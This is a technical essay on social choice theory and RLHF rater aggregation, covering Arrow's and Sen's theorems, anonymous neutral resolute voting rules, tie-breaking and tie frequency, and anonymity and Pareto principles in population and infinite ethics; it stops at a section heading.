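The Borda count and Copeland's rule satisfy both Pareto efficiency and anonymity, so the two conditions conflict only when a developer adds a further requirement. Either of two common requirements is enough to cause a conflict. Independence of irrelevant alternatives (IIA) requires the order of two answers to depend only on how raters rank those two. The other requirement is that the rule choose a single winner without favouring any answer in advance.

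### Arrow's theorem

Arrow's theorem applies to rules that turn every possible profile into an ordering, which is a complete and transitive ranking that may contain ties. With three or more answers and finitely many raters, every such rule that satisfies weak Pareto and IIA has a dictator. An anonymous rule for two or more raters has no dictator, so it must violate weak Pareto or IIA, or fail to produce an ordering on some profiles.

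The Borda count and Copeland's rule violate IIA. Serial dictatorship satisfies IIA and Pareto efficiency but not anonymity, while the constant rule satisfies IIA and anonymity but not Pareto efficiency. Pairwise majority voting meets all three conditions, but it sometimes produces a cycle instead of an ordering.

The proof uses decisive groups of raters. A group is decisive if, for every pair of answers $x$ and $y$, the rule ranks $x$ above $y$ whenever all the group's members prefer $x$. Under Arrow's conditions, a group is decisive if it prevails on even one pair when all other raters have the opposite preference.

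Suppose the rule ranks the sharp joke (a) above the mild joke (b) when raters 1, 2 and 3 prefer a and raters 4 and 5 prefer b. Add the refusal (c), and suppose raters 1 to 3 rank a, b, c, while raters 4 and 5 put b first, with a and c below it in either order. The rule ranks a above b by assumption, and b above c because all five raters do, so by transitivity it ranks a above c. This holds however raters 4 and 5 rank a and c, and by IIA the rule's ranking of that pair depends only on how each rater ranks a against c. The rule therefore ranks a above c whenever raters 1 to 3 all do. If raters 1 to 3 instead rank c, a, b and the other two put a last, the same reasoning shows that the rule ranks c above b whenever raters 1 to 3 all do. Repeating these two steps gives the same result for all six ordered pairs.

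The five raters' original ballots now lead to a contradiction. Raters 1 to 3 rank the options in the order a, b, c, and raters 4 and 5 rank them in the order b, c, a. All five prefer b to c, so weak Pareto puts b above c, but the rule must also compare a with c.

Suppose the rule ranks a above c, as raters 1 to 3 do, although the other two rank c above a. Those three raters are then decisive, and by anonymity so are any three raters. Let raters 1 and 2 rank a, b, c, raters 3 and 4 rank b, c, a, and rater 5 rank c, a, b. Three raters prefer a to b, four prefer b to c, and three prefer c to a. The rule must follow all three preferences, which form a cycle.

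Suppose instead that the rule ranks c at least as high as a. Since b is above c, b must also be above a. This matches the ranking of raters 4 and 5 and goes against the other three, so raters 4 and 5 are decisive. By anonymity, raters 1 and 2 are also decisive, but the rule cannot match both pairs' rankings when they disagree.

Arrow assumed that no rater is a dictator, which is weaker than anonymity, so his theorem needs a longer proof. The proof splits a decisive group in two, shows that one of the parts is decisive, and repeats this until a single rater remains.

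### The Pareto extension rule

The last case of the proof relied on ties being transitive, because it covered the possibility that a and c tie. People's own ties often aren't transitive. Someone may notice no difference between 20 and 21 degrees, or between 21 and 22, and still find 22 warmer than 20.

Amartya Sen (1970) therefore required only that strict preferences be transitive, a condition called quasi-transitivity. He proved that if the collective ranking is complete and quasi-transitive for every profile, then only one rule satisfies strict Pareto, anonymity and IIA. This is the Pareto extension rule:

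$$x \succ y \iff x \succsim_i y \text{ for every } i \text{ and } x \succ_j y \text{ for some } j$$

All other pairs tie. For the five raters, the mild joke ranks above the refusal, and the sharp joke ties with both. This isn't an ordering, because an ordering that tied the sharp joke with the refusal would also have to rank the mild joke above the sharp joke.

The rule is so cautious because, even when ties need not be transitive, letting a large group decide one pair would let smaller groups decide every pair. Suppose four raters could overrule the fifth on some pair. They would then be decisive on every pair, and by anonymity so would any other four. Now suppose rater 1 ranks c > a > b, raters 2 to 4 rank a > b > c, and rater 5 ranks b > c > a. Raters 1 to 4 impose a over b, and raters 2 to 5 impose b over c, so a ranks above c. Only raters 2, 3 and 4 prefer a to c, so those three are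 decisive, and by anonymity so are any three. The same construction with raters 1 to 3 and raters 3 to 5 makes rater 3 decisive alone. By anonymity every rater would then be decisive, which is impossible when two of them disagree.

Weymark (1984), in *Arrow's theorem with social quasi-orderings*, derives Sen's result from a theorem by Allan Gibbard. With weak Pareto but without anonymity, Gibbard's conditions produce an oligarchy, a group that prevails when its members agree and whose members can each veto a preference. If anonymity is also required, the group must include all raters.

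*Aggregating Rankings of Coalitions to Rank Individuals* (2026) describes Sen's rule as an escape route from Arrow's theorem, but the rule ranks one response above another only when the raters are unanimous. If each rater independently has a 90% chance of preferring the mild joke to the refusal, five raters will be unanimous about 59% of the time, and fifty raters about 0.5% of the time. Hiring more raters gives the developer a better estimate of what people prefer, but it makes the rule less likely to rank either response above the other.

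Weymark also considers keeping full transitivity but allowing some pairs to remain unranked. Again, only one rule satisfies strict Pareto, anonymity and IIA, and it leaves a pair unranked whenever two raters disagree about it. This makes little difference to the choice of an answer, because both rules leave the same answers unbeaten if no rater reports a tie. For the five raters, those answers are the two jokes.

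A developer could require even less, only that strict preferences never form a cycle. *The Impossibility of the Almost Pareto Principles* (2025), which concerns populations of different sizes, notes that anonymity still gives every individual a kind of veto under its assumptions. With few answers, a rule can avoid this veto. Suppose five raters rank three answers without ties, and one answer beats another if at least four raters prefer it. A cycle would need at least four raters to support each of its three steps, or twelve supporting preferences in total. Each rater can support at most two of the steps, so five raters can supply only ten, and no cycle can form. This rule satisfies Pareto efficiency, anonymity and IIA, and no single rater can block the other four. But it still leaves the sharp joke tied with both other answers, because both comparisons split 3 to 2.

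### Mishra's argument about RLHF

Mishra (2023), in *AI Alignment and Social Choice*, applies Arrow's theorem to RLHF and concludes that there is no unique voting rule for training models that treats every rater equally. Mishra adds that a democratic process should give every rater the same weight, which requires more than ruling out a dictator.

Arrow's theorem does not by itself rule out treating all raters equally. The Borda count does this and fails only one of Arrow's conditions, IIA. Mishra's conclusion therefore depends on IIA, which fitted reward scores already violate, since with complete comparisons and unrestricted rewards they rank answers as the Borda count does. Developers using RLHF therefore do not have to choose between a dictator and inconsistency. One drawback is that rules that violate IIA can give raters a reason to misreport their preferences.

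The argument also requires that raters might hold any preferences. Duncan Black showed that pairwise majority voting always produces an ordering if the number of raters is odd and their ballots are single-peaked. It then satisfies Pareto efficiency, anonymity and IIA. Ballots are single-peaked if the answers can be placed on one line so that each rater has a favourite and likes answers less as they get further from it in either direction. All five ballots are single-peaked on the line from the refusal through the mild joke to the sharp joke. The cycle in the proof needed a rater who ranked the refusal first, the sharp joke second and the mild joke last. Such raters may be rare for jokes about religion, but it seems unlikely that one line could capture disagreements about humour, medicine and politics at once.

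The third assumption is that everyone shares one collective ranking. A developer who trains different models for different groups doesn't need a shared ranking. Mishra similarly recommends aligning models with the preferences of particular groups of users.

Mishra is more convincing in saying that equal treatment does not determine a unique rule. In one of the paper's examples, 30% of raters rank three outputs 1, 2, 3, another 45% rank them 2, 3, 1, and the remaining 25% rank them 3, 1, 2. Output 2 wins if the rule counts only first places. If output 3 is eliminated for having the fewest, its supporters move to output 1, which then wins by 55% to 45%. (Mishra's text swaps these two winners.) Pairwise majority voting gives a cycle, since majorities prefer 1 to 2, 2 to 3, and 3 to 1. This is a good reason for Mishra's proposal that developers publish their voting rule, but having too many rules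 that treat raters equally is a different problem from the one in Arrow's theorem, which is that no rule meets all his conditions.

Mishra's other argument uses Sen's theorem on individual rights. Sen gave at least two people the right to decide between two outcomes that differ only in something private, such as the colour of their own walls. He proved that no rule can both respect these rights on every profile and satisfy the Pareto condition. Mishra illustrates this with three statements about a political party: that it is fascist (1), that it is not (2), and that its agenda is complicated (3). Rater A ranks them 3, 1, 2 and rater B ranks them 2, 3, 1. According to Mishra, respect for individual preferences puts 3 above 1 and 2 above 3.

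These preferences don't conflict. The order 2, 3, 1 respects both rights and the raters' only shared preference, which is for 3 over 1. The example would work if rater B ranked the statements 1, 2, 3, as the corresponding person does in Sen's original case. Both raters would then prefer 1 to 2, and the three requirements would form a cycle.

Even with this repair, the theorem implies only that each rule fails on some profiles, and not necessarily for every user. It therefore does not support Mishra's claim that any model trained with RLHF will be misaligned with every user in some respect. The conflict also depends on people caring about each other's private matters. If a model can answer each user separately, the conflict arises only when raters have preferences about the answers other people receive.

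### A single winner

Suppose the developer gives up IIA but needs exactly one winner, for example to include one model answer in a training set. A rule that always produces exactly one winner is called resolute. The developer may also want the rule to be neutral between answers.

With two answers and two raters who disagree, no rule is anonymous, neutral and resolute. *Most Equitable Voting Rules* (Xia, 2022) gives a short proof. Suppose the rule picks a. Swapping the names of the two answers turns each rater's ballot into the other's, so by neutrality the winner must now be b. But the set of ballots is the same as before, so by anonymity the winner must still be a.

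With a third answer, such a rule can exist, but it violates Pareto efficiency. Suppose rater 1 ranks a, b, c and rater 2 ranks b, a, c. Swapping a and b again leaves the set of ballots unchanged, so neither can win. The rule must choose c, which both raters rank last.

The table shows an anonymous, neutral and resolute rule, with rater 1's ballot fixed at a, b, c. The conflict appears for only one of the six ballots that rater 2 might submit.

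| Rater 2's ballot | Winner | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| a, b, c | a | both raters rank it first |
| a, c, b | a | both raters rank it first |
| b, a, c | c | symmetry excludes a and b |
| b, c, a | b | most Borda points |
| c, a, b | a | most Borda points |
| c, b, a | b | symmetry excludes a and c |

If all ballots are equally likely, then one time in six the rule must choose the answer that both raters rank last. The other five times, its choice is Pareto efficient.

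### Moulin's conditions

Whether an anonymous, neutral and resolute rule exists depends on the numbers of raters and answers. *Anonymous, neutral, and resolute social choice revisited* (Ozkes and Sanver, 2020) gives two conditions that Hervé Moulin proved for ballots without ties. Such a rule exists if and only if the number of answers cannot be written as a sum of divisors of the number of raters, where each divisor exceeds 1 and may be repeated. A rule that is also Pareto efficient exists if and only if the number of raters has no prime divisor less than or equal to the number of answers.

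| Raters | Answers | Anonymous, neutral and resolute rule | Also Pareto efficient |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3 | exists | impossible |
| 4 | 3 | exists | impossible |
| 5 | 3 | exists | exists |
| 6 | 3 | impossible | impossible |
| 15 | 4 | exists | impossible |
| 100 | 4 | impossible | impossible |
| 101 | 4 | exists | exists |

Divisors matter because a profile can be symmetric. For example, six raters can split evenly among the rankings abc, bca, and cab. Replacing a with b, b with c, and c with a then leaves the set of ballots unchanged, so no answer can win. Rotating $d$ answers in this way requires $d$ groups of equal size, so $d$ must divide the number of raters. If several such rotations cover all the answers, every answer is excluded. Six raters therefore cannot choose among five answers, because one rotation can cover two answers and another can cover the other three.

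Pareto efficiency makes the problem worse because rotating just two answers is then enough to cause a conflict. Suppose half the raters rank A first and B second, the other half rank B first and A second, and all of them agree on the order of the remaining answers. Symmetry excludes A and B, and Pareto efficiency excludes the rest because every rater prefers A and B to them, so no answer can be chosen.

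Campbell and Kelly (2015) found in *The finer structure of resolute, neutral, and anonymous social choice correspondences* that when the number of answers exceeds the smallest prime divisor of the number of raters, every anonymous, neutral and resolute rule sometimes picks an answer that everyone ranks near the bottom. Ozkes and Sanver describe that answer as being in the bottom half of every ballot. Campbell and Kelly also found that if the number of raters has two or more different prime divisors, anonymous, neutral and resolute rules exist for only finitely many numbers of answers. With 15 raters, for example, they exist only for 2, 4 and 7 answers.

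When Moulin's stricter condition holds, a simple procedure that Ozkes and Sanver call the iterative plurality rule satisfies all four requirements. It keeps the answers with the most first places, deletes the others from the ballots, and counts again until nothing changes. The remaining answers then have equally many first places, and each rater ranks exactly one of them first, so the number of remaining answers must divide the number of raters. With five raters and three answers, only one answer can remain. For the original ballots, that answer is the sharp joke, which has three of the five first places.

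More generally, Ozkes and Sanver prove that every anonymous, neutral and Pareto efficient rule must sometimes produce a tie of each size that divides the number of raters and does not exceed the number of answers. With six raters and four answers, two-way and three-way ties are unavoidable, but a four-way tie is not. The iterative plurality rule produces only ties of these unavoidable sizes.

A developer could therefore avoid the problem by choosing the size of the panel, but the problem can return if a rater doesn't submit a ballot. If only four of five raters submit ballots, for example, no efficient rule of this kind exists even for two answers.

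### Ways to choose between tied answers

When one rater ranks the options a, b, c and the other ranks them b, a, c, a rule can avoid choosing c in several ways. Each keeps Pareto efficiency but gives up something else.

| Method | Result | What it gives up |
|---|---|---|
| Report a tie | a and b | a single winner |
| Draw lots | a or b, each with probability one half | a result fixed by the ballots |
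| Favour an answer in advance | a, if a is first on the list | neutrality |
| Give one rater a casting vote | a, if rater 1 has the casting vote | anonymity |

A tie is often harmless in RLHF, because a reward model can give two answers the same score. Reinforcement learning still determines how often the model produces each answer. If training includes the usual penalty for drifting from the starting model, the best policy produces the two answers in the same ratio as the starting model does.

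Drawing lots treats the raters and the answers equally, but the same ballots can lead to different results. This matters less for a language model that already samples its answers at random. Some rules, such as maximal lotteries, are designed to return probabilities.

Breaking ties with a list of favoured answers is predictable and may reflect a sensible priority, such as preferring the more cautious answer when raters are evenly divided. But a tie-breaking rule need not favour the same answer every time. Ozkes and Sanver propose consequential neutrality, which requires only that every answer win on the same number of profiles. With two raters and three answers, the developer can meet this requirement by breaking ties in favour of a over b, b over c, and c over a. The requirement isn't always compatible with anonymity and Pareto efficiency. With two raters and two answers, anonymity requires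 the same winner in both profiles where the raters disagree. Pareto efficiency requires that answer to win when both raters prefer it too, so it wins three of the four profiles.

A rater with a casting vote has a role like a committee chair's. Bubboloni and Gori describe a weaker form of anonymity for such cases, which divides raters into subcommittees and requires equal influence only within each. For example, a chair would form one subcommittee and four ordinary members another. The members could exchange ballots with each other without changing the result, but an exchange with the chair could change it.

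There is no method that avoids all these costs. Feys (2026), in *An Axiomatic Theory of Tie-Breaking*, proves that when a symmetry exchanges two tied options, a strict ranking has to draw on something outside the data, such as a coin, a fixed list or a chosen voter. Otherwise the tie remains. (Feys applies the word anonymity to the options, which corresponds to neutrality here.)

But many ties do not involve such a symmetry. If two raters rank a, b, c and c, b, a, all three answers have two Borda points. A rule could still choose b without favouring any rater or answer, because b is the only answer that both raters put in the middle. Xia calls a tie-breaking method most equitable if it preserves anonymity and neutrality on every profile where this is possible, proves that such a method always exists, and gives an efficient algorithm for complete rankings. *Computing Most Equitable Voting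 Rules* (Xia, 2024) extends the approach to raters who rank only some of the answers. Its algorithm also reports whether any rule could have satisfied both conditions on the profile.

### How often ties occur

If voters choose independently and at random between two answers, the probability of an even split is about 8% with 100 voters, 0.8% with 10,000, and zero with any odd number. *How Likely Are Large Elections Tied?* (Xia, 2020) shows that the same pattern holds for many rules with three or more answers. When all rankings are equally likely, the probability of a tie is either zero or falls in proportion to $1/\sqrt{n}$ for $n$ voters.

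Real votes are not uniformly random. In the PrefLib collection of preference data, Xia found ties in 1.6% of cases under the Borda count and 2.6% under Copeland's rule. Ties occurred in 31.3% of cases under the veto rule, which chooses the option that the fewest voters rank last, because some cases had more options than voters. *Collecting, Classifying, Analyzing, and Using Real-World Elections* (2022) reports ties in 1% of elections under the Borda count and about 5% under the other rules it considers. Ties were at least three times as common in elections where no candidate beat every other candidate in pairwise votes.

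Choosing several winners can make ties much more frequent. *Ties in Multiwinner Approval Voting* (2023) reports tie probabilities from 5% to nearly 100% in simulated elections of five winners from 30 candidates, depending on the rule and the number of voters. A developer who selects the best five of 30 generated answers might also face frequent ties.

Ties are also more common in small panels than in these elections. If two raters choose at random between two answers, they disagree half the time, and four raters split evenly 37.5% of the time. With three answers and two raters whose rankings are random, the Borda count gives a tie for first place a third of the time. Half of those ties are unavoidable, but in the other half a rule could choose the answer that both raters ranked second.

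With more raters, the tie-breaking method makes a large difference. In *The Smoothed Possibility of Social Choice*, Xia (2020) studied how often a single-winner rule violates anonymity or neutrality when each voter's ranking includes some independent noise. For many common rules, breaking ties by a fixed list or a casting vote leads to violations at a rate of order $n^{-0.5}$ under the model's assumptions. Breaking ties with a ranking that uniquely occurs most often among the ballots reduces this to order $n^{-m!/4}$ for $m$ answers. With three answers and 100 raters, and ignoring constant factors, this reduces violations from one profile in ten to one in a thousand.

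## Does a Pareto comparison depend on who is who?

A Pareto comparison depends on who is who because it tracks each person from one outcome to the other. Suppose Ann has 1 unit of welfare and Ben has 2, written (1, 2). Moving to (1, 3) is a Pareto improvement, but moving to (3, 1) is not, because Ben loses a unit. An anonymous comparison considers only how many people have each level of welfare, so it treats (1, 3) and (3, 1) as the same. It may be the only comparison available when the data do not show which ratings came from the same person.

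Philosophers and economists disagree about whether (3, 1) is better than (1, 2). The answer depends on what anonymity means and on whether one person's gain can make up for another's loss.

### Three invariance conditions

Anonymity of a rule compares different profiles, such as those before and after Ann and Ben exchange utility functions. The other two conditions concern outcomes within a single profile. Write $w$ and $v$ for lists of welfare levels, and $\pi(w)$ for the list after people exchange levels according to the permutation $\pi$. Outcome anonymity requires that

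$$w \sim \pi(w)$$

while permutation invariance requires only that

$$w \succsim v \iff \pi(w) \succsim \pi(v)$$

The names for these conditions vary. Goodman and Lederman note in *Maximal Social Welfare Relations on Infinite Populations Satisfying Permutation Invariance* that Amartya Sen used "anonymity" for permutation invariance. The table shows that the three conditions differ.

| Method of ranking outcomes | Anonymity of the rule | Outcome anonymity | Permutation invariance |
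|---|---|---|---|
| Total welfare | yes | yes | yes |
| Pareto ranking | yes | no | yes |
| Majority voting | yes | no | yes |
| Total or minimum, depending on Ann | no | yes | yes |
| Total with Ann counted twice | no | no | no |

The Pareto ranking places one outcome at least as high as another if nobody is worse off in it, and leaves the two unranked if each is worse for someone. It therefore leaves (3, 1) and (1, 3) unranked, although outcome anonymity requires ranking them as equally good because they contain the same levels. Majority voting also violates outcome anonymity, and can even rank one such outcome above another. If Ann, Ben and Cat have (1, 2, 3) in one outcome and (2, 3, 1) in another, the second wins because Ann and Ben prefer it.

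The fourth method uses total welfare if Ann is better off in outcome x than in outcome y, and minimum welfare otherwise. Both measures treat permuted outcomes as equally good, so the method satisfies outcome anonymity on every profile. But its choice can change if Ann and Ben exchange utility functions. Suppose x gives Ann 4 and Ben 0, while y gives each of them 1. Ann is better off in x, so the method uses the total and chooses x. After the exchange, Ann is worse off in x, so it uses the minimum and chooses y.

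For a transitive ranking, outcome anonymity implies permutation invariance, because replacing each outcome with an equally good one cannot change the comparison. With finitely many people, the converse holds if the ranking is also complete. If (3, 1) were better than (1, 3), exchanging Ann and Ben in both outcomes would make (1, 3) better than (3, 1), a contradiction. In larger groups, repeating the permutation eventually returns everyone to their original level, so a strict preference would create a cycle, which transitivity rules out. Majority voting produces such a cycle, from (1, 2, 3) to (2, 3, 1) to (3, 1, 2) and back. Someone who accepts permutation invariance but rejects outcome anonymity must therefore leave some outcomes unranked or give up transitivity.

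### The Suppes-Sen principle

Together with strict Pareto and transitivity, outcome anonymity settles the comparison between (3, 1) and (1, 2):

$$(3,1) \sim (1,3) \succ (1,2)$$

The first step swaps Ann and Ben, and the second is a Pareto improvement for Ben. The general principle, called anonymous Pareto or the Suppes-Sen grading principle, is that one outcome is better than another if some permutation of it is Pareto superior to the other. We can apply it by sorting both lists from lowest to highest and comparing them position by position.

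Anonymous Pareto leaves many outcomes unranked. For example, it does not rank (3, 0) against (1, 1), because sorting (3, 0) gives (0, 3), which is lower than (1, 1) in the first position and higher in the second. Maximising expected welfare favours (3, 0), because a person with an equal chance of being Ann or Ben would expect 1.5 units from it and 1 from (1, 1).

Fish (2018), in *Against Anonymous Pareto*, argues that the reasons for accepting strict Pareto are reasons to doubt the anonymous version. In an ordinary Pareto improvement, every reason favours the change, so nobody has a complaint. In a move from (1, 2) to (3, 1), Ben loses a unit, and his complaint isn't answered by the fact that someone else now has more than he used to have.

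Fish objects to the first step of the derivation, arguing that even if Ann's good and Ben's good count equally, an option can be better than helping Ann without being better than helping Ben. Suppose a doctor can give one patient 20 more years of life or another patient 21. Anonymous Pareto implies that helping the second patient is better, but many people doubt that a single year should decide the matter. Fish is inclined to agree, given certain assumptions. If the doctor could give either patient 20 years, choosing either might be permissible, but equal permissibility need not be transitive in the way equal goodness is.

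One defence of the principle is that Ben has no complaint, because people have no claim to particular benefits before institutions assign them. Fish replies that this doesn't show that (3, 1) is better. Maximin ranks it equal to (1, 2), since the minimum is 1 in both, and a follower of John Rawls might even object that inequality has grown without benefiting the worst-off.

A better defence accepts Ben's complaint and weighs it against Ann's gain. The ranking by individual gains and losses that Adler defends does this, and the example suggests how it can still satisfy anonymity. Ben falls from 2 to 1, and Ann rises from 1 to 3. If a change between two given levels counts equally for everyone, Ann's rise from 1 to 2 cancels Ben's fall, and her rise from 2 to 3 remains. This holds whether or not a unit matters more to people who are badly off.

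The argument will not persuade someone who denies that Ann's gain can compensate for Ben's loss. But if a single complaint were always enough to prevent a ranking, (100, 1) would not be better than (1, 2) either, which is hard to accept. A critic who accepts that a gain of 99 outweighs Ben's loss has accepted compensation between people, and needs another reason to reject it when the gain is 2.

### When different people would exist

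Francis (2021), in *Anonymity and Non-Identity Cases*, defends anonymity with choices that determine who will exist. Suppose either Eve will exist with a better life or Adam with a worse one, and nobody else is affected. It seems better overall if Eve exists. Francis generalises this as the Non-Identity Principle. Its weak form is that adding a better life to a population is better than adding a worse one, provided the population doesn't already include either person.

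Francis infers that if the two lives are equally good, the resulting populations are equally good too. The reason is that a slight improvement to either life would tip the balance, which philosophers usually take as evidence of equality. Outcome anonymity then follows from transitivity. With Ann and Ben, one newcomer is enough to show this:

$$\{\text{Ann } 3, \text{Ben } 1\} \sim \{\text{Cat } 3, \text{Ben } 1\} \sim \{\text{Cat } 3, \text{Ann } 1\} \sim \{\text{Ben } 3, \text{Ann } 1\}$$

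Each step replaces one person with an absent person at the same level. Francis's general proof replaces everyone with newcomers, one at a time, and then replaces the newcomers in the same way. A similar proof establishes anonymous Pareto.

A critic might accept the weak form and reject the inference to equal goodness. That would not help much. In the next chain, the first three steps replace someone with a person who has a worse life, and the last is an ordinary Pareto comparison:

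$$\begin{aligned}\{\text{Ann } 30, \text{Ben } 15\} &\succ \{\text{Cat } 28, \text{Ben } 15\} \succ \{\text{Cat } 28, \text{Ann } 12\} \\ &\succ \{\text{Ben } 25, \text{Ann } 12\} \succ \{\text{Ben } 20, \text{Ann } 10\}\end{aligned}$$

By transitivity, the first outcome is better than the last, although Ben has 15 in the first and 20 in the last. So even the weak principle allows Ann's gain to justify Ben's loss.

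Francis also argues that rejecting the Non-Identity Principle has implausible results. Consider three populations, where a dash means that the person never exists.

| Population | Adam | Steve | Eve |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60 | 80 | – |
| B | 60 | – | 40 |
| C | 80 | 60 | – |

C seems clearly better than B, since Adam is better off and Steve has a better life than Eve would have had. A and C contain the same people with their levels of well-being swapped. If A and C are equally good, then A must be better than B, as the Non-Identity Principle implies. Anyone who accepts that A and C are equally good but denies that A is better than B must also deny that C is better than B.

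This second argument assumes that exchanging levels among the same people makes no difference. Francis calls this the uncontroversial part of anonymity, but Fish disputes it. Francis discusses a case by Derek Parfit that makes the assumption less obvious. One hundred people have levels 1 to 100, with Person One at the bottom. In the alternative, Person One has 100 and everyone else has one unit less. The distributions are the same, but it may seem wrong to move from the second outcome to the first, because Person One would lose 99 so that each of the others could gain 1. Francis replies that it is enough to assume anonymity for exchanges between two people. Ninety-nine such exchanges turn one outcome into the other, and in each, one person gains what the other loses.

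The critic's best option is to reject Francis's assumption that the ranking of two outcomes doesn't depend on which other outcomes are available. If a complaint depends on what a person could have had, the ranking may depend on these alternatives. The intermediate populations with Cat would then be irrelevant to a choice in which Cat could never exist. Parfit's Two-Tier View, on which replacing people with better-off people matters less than benefiting the same people, also requires either this dependence or cyclic rankings. Francis acknowledges that readers who find anonymity incredible might accept this dependence. It fits Fish's focus on complaints, but it means that adding an option nobody chooses could reverse the ranking of two others.

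### When nobody knows who is who

Under uncertainty, even a comparison between the same people can depend on how we describe them. In an example from *Frege's Puzzle and the Ex Ante Pareto Principle*, a doctor has one dose of medicine for two patients, Alice and Belinda. A full dose gives a patient 10 units of welfare, half a dose gives 4, and no dose gives 0. The doctor knows that the patient who arrived first is called Ms Smith and the other Ms Jones, but not which of them is Alice.

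If the doctor gives the dose to the first arrival, Alice and Belinda each have an expected welfare of 5. Splitting the dose gives each of them 4, so serving the first arrival appears to be a Pareto improvement in expected welfare. But Ms Smith and Ms Jones are the same two people, and under those names their expected welfare is 10 and 0 respectively if the first arrival gets the dose. Ms Jones would do better if the doctor split the dose.

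The paper recommends calling a policy superior only if it is superior under every suitable way of identifying the people. Under this rule, the first arrival's advantage prevents a Pareto ranking. If superiority under just one way were enough, the Pareto principle would be equivalent to a version of utilitarianism.

### Infinitely many people

Ranking outcomes by total welfare satisfies both strict Pareto and outcome anonymity when there are finitely many people, but the two conditions contradict each other when there are infinitely many. Suppose there is one person for every integer, and everyone from person 0 upwards has 1 unit of welfare while everyone below has none. If each person then gets the level of the person one place lower, person 0 drops from 1 to 0 and no one else's level changes. Strict Pareto ranks the new outcome as worse, but outcome anonymity ranks the two as equally good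 because the same levels have only been rearranged among people.

| Person | … | −2 | −1 | 0 | 1 | 2 | … |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | … | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | … |
| After | … | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | … |

The second outcome is a permutation of the first, so outcome anonymity requires them to be equally good. But person 0 loses a unit and nobody gains, so strict Pareto requires the second to be worse. The permutation maps the infinite set of well-off people into a proper subset of itself. This cannot happen with a finite set, because a permutation preserves the number of well-off people. Rater pools are finite, so the impossibility does not apply to them directly.

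If welfare can take enough levels, outcome anonymity contradicts even weak Pareto. When person $n$ has the level $n/(1+|n|)$, which lies between −1 and 1 and rises with $n$, the same shift makes everyone worse off. *Infinite Population Utilitarian Criteria* (Asheim, Kamaga and Zuber, 2022) credits the general incompatibility to Fleurbaey and Michel.

### Keeping strict Pareto

One response is to require anonymity only for permutations that move finitely many people. This weaker condition, finite anonymity, is compatible with strict Pareto, but Basu and Mitra proved in 2003 that no function assigning a real number to each outcome can satisfy both if the set of welfare levels is rich enough. Svensson showed in 1980 that some complete rankings satisfy both, but according to Goodman and Lederman, later work established that nobody can describe such a ranking explicitly.

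Finite anonymity also permits rankings that depend on the order in which people appear. The catching-up criterion adds up welfare person by person and ranks one outcome as at least as good as another if its running total eventually stays at least as high. It ranks (2, 1, 2, 1, …) above (1, 1, 2, 1, 1, 2, …). Yet both streams contain infinitely many people at each level, and Askell (2018) points out in *Pareto Principles in Infinite Ethics* that they could contain the same people at the same levels, born in a different order.

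Permutation invariance rules out the catching-up criterion but is compatible with strict Pareto. However, Askell proved that these two conditions, together with transitivity, leave many infinite outcomes incomparable. A simple version of the proof divides everyone into two infinite groups, A and B, and singles out one member of B, called Bea.

| Outcome | A | B without Bea | Bea |
|---|---|---|---|
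| $w_1$ | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| $w_2$ | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| $w_3$ | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| $w_4$ | 1 | 0 | 1 |

Suppose $w_1$ is at least as good as $w_2$. Some permutation sends A to B without Bea, and sends the whole of B to A together with Bea, since all these groups are equally large. It turns $w_1$ into $w_3$ and $w_2$ into $w_4$, so by permutation invariance $w_3$ is at least as good as $w_4$. Bea is the only person whose level differs between $w_2$ and $w_3$, or between $w_4$ and $w_1$, so strict Pareto completes a cycle:

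$$w_2 \succ w_3 \succsim w_4 \succ w_1 \succsim w_2$$

This contradicts transitivity, so $w_1$ is not at least as good as $w_2$. The same argument with A and B exchanged shows that $w_2$ is not at least as good as $w_1$.

The result also applies when one outcome looks much better. Askell describes two worlds, each with infinitely many islands of four people. Three people on every island are happy in the world called Clement, but only one per island is happy in Stormy. If the worlds have no inhabitants in common, they are incomparable.

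One objection is that the permuted worlds are impossible, for instance because people could not have had different parents. Askell replies that these worlds are logically possible, which is enough to compare them ethically. Askell gives up completeness rather than the other conditions, but admits that widespread incomparability creates serious puzzles about which actions are permissible.

Goodman and Lederman showed that if the only levels are 0 and 1, a ranking that satisfies strict Pareto and permutation invariance can rank $w$ at least as good as $v$ only when finitely many people are better off in $v$ and at least as many are better off in $w$. The ranking that makes all these comparisons satisfies both conditions itself, and it includes every "at least as good as" comparison made by any other ranking that does.

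Their main theorem allows any real-valued levels, provided that each outcome contains only finitely many different ones. The largest ranking then places $w$ at least as high as $v$ if the sum

$$\sum_x \bigl(w(x) - v(x)\bigr)$$

has a limit that is zero, positive or plus infinity, whatever the order of addition. This theorem needs a further axiom, quasi-independence. It requires that if $w$ is at least as good as $v$, averaging both person by person with a third outcome, using the same weights, preserves the comparison. The axiom excludes some egalitarian views, so an egalitarian need not accept the limit on comparisons. The theorem also fails when outcomes may contain infinitely many levels. For example, if infinitely many people have 1 in $w$ and 0 in $v$, while others have 0 in $w$ and 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on in $v$, the sum has no fixed limit, but a larger ranking can still place $w$ higher.

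### Keeping outcome anonymity

Asheim and colleagues keep outcome anonymity because there may be no natural way to match people across outcomes with different populations. They therefore have to weaken strict Pareto. In a companion paper, they showed that under their continuity, monotonicity and equity axioms, raising one person's welfare can make an outcome better only if that person's welfare is below the limit inferior, the lowest level around which infinitely many people cluster.

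In (1, 0, 1, 1, 1, …) the limit inferior is 1, so helping the one person at 0 can count as an improvement. In (1, 0, 1, 0, …) the limit inferior is 0, and raising a single person from 0 to 1 makes no difference. This avoids the contradiction, but it ignores a benefit to one person that makes nobody else worse off.

Dubey and Laguzzi (2026), in *A Social Welfare Function Satisfying Anonymity and Almost Weak Pareto*, examine a weaker condition. Almost weak Pareto requires an outcome to be better if nobody is worse off and all but finitely many people are better off. They proved that a numerical welfare function can satisfy this condition and finite anonymity if and only if the possible welfare levels contain no subset ordered like the integers, with no lowest and no highest member. The levels 1, 2, 3 and so on meet this requirement. The interval from 0 to 1 does not, because it contains sequences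 such as …, 1/4, 1/3, 1/2, 2/3, 3/4, …

For the levels 1, 2, 3 and so on, their function first compares the number of people at level 1 and ranks the outcome with fewer as better. If the counts are finite and equal, it compares the numbers at level 2, and so on. If both outcomes have infinitely many people at a level, higher levels don't affect the comparison. The function depends only on these counts, so it is invariant under all permutations, including infinite ones. If infinitely many people remain at level 1, raising one of them to level 2 leaves its value unchanged. Almost weak Pareto permits this because infinitely many people have gained nothing.

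## Does a reward model trained on pooled comparisons respect unanimous raters?

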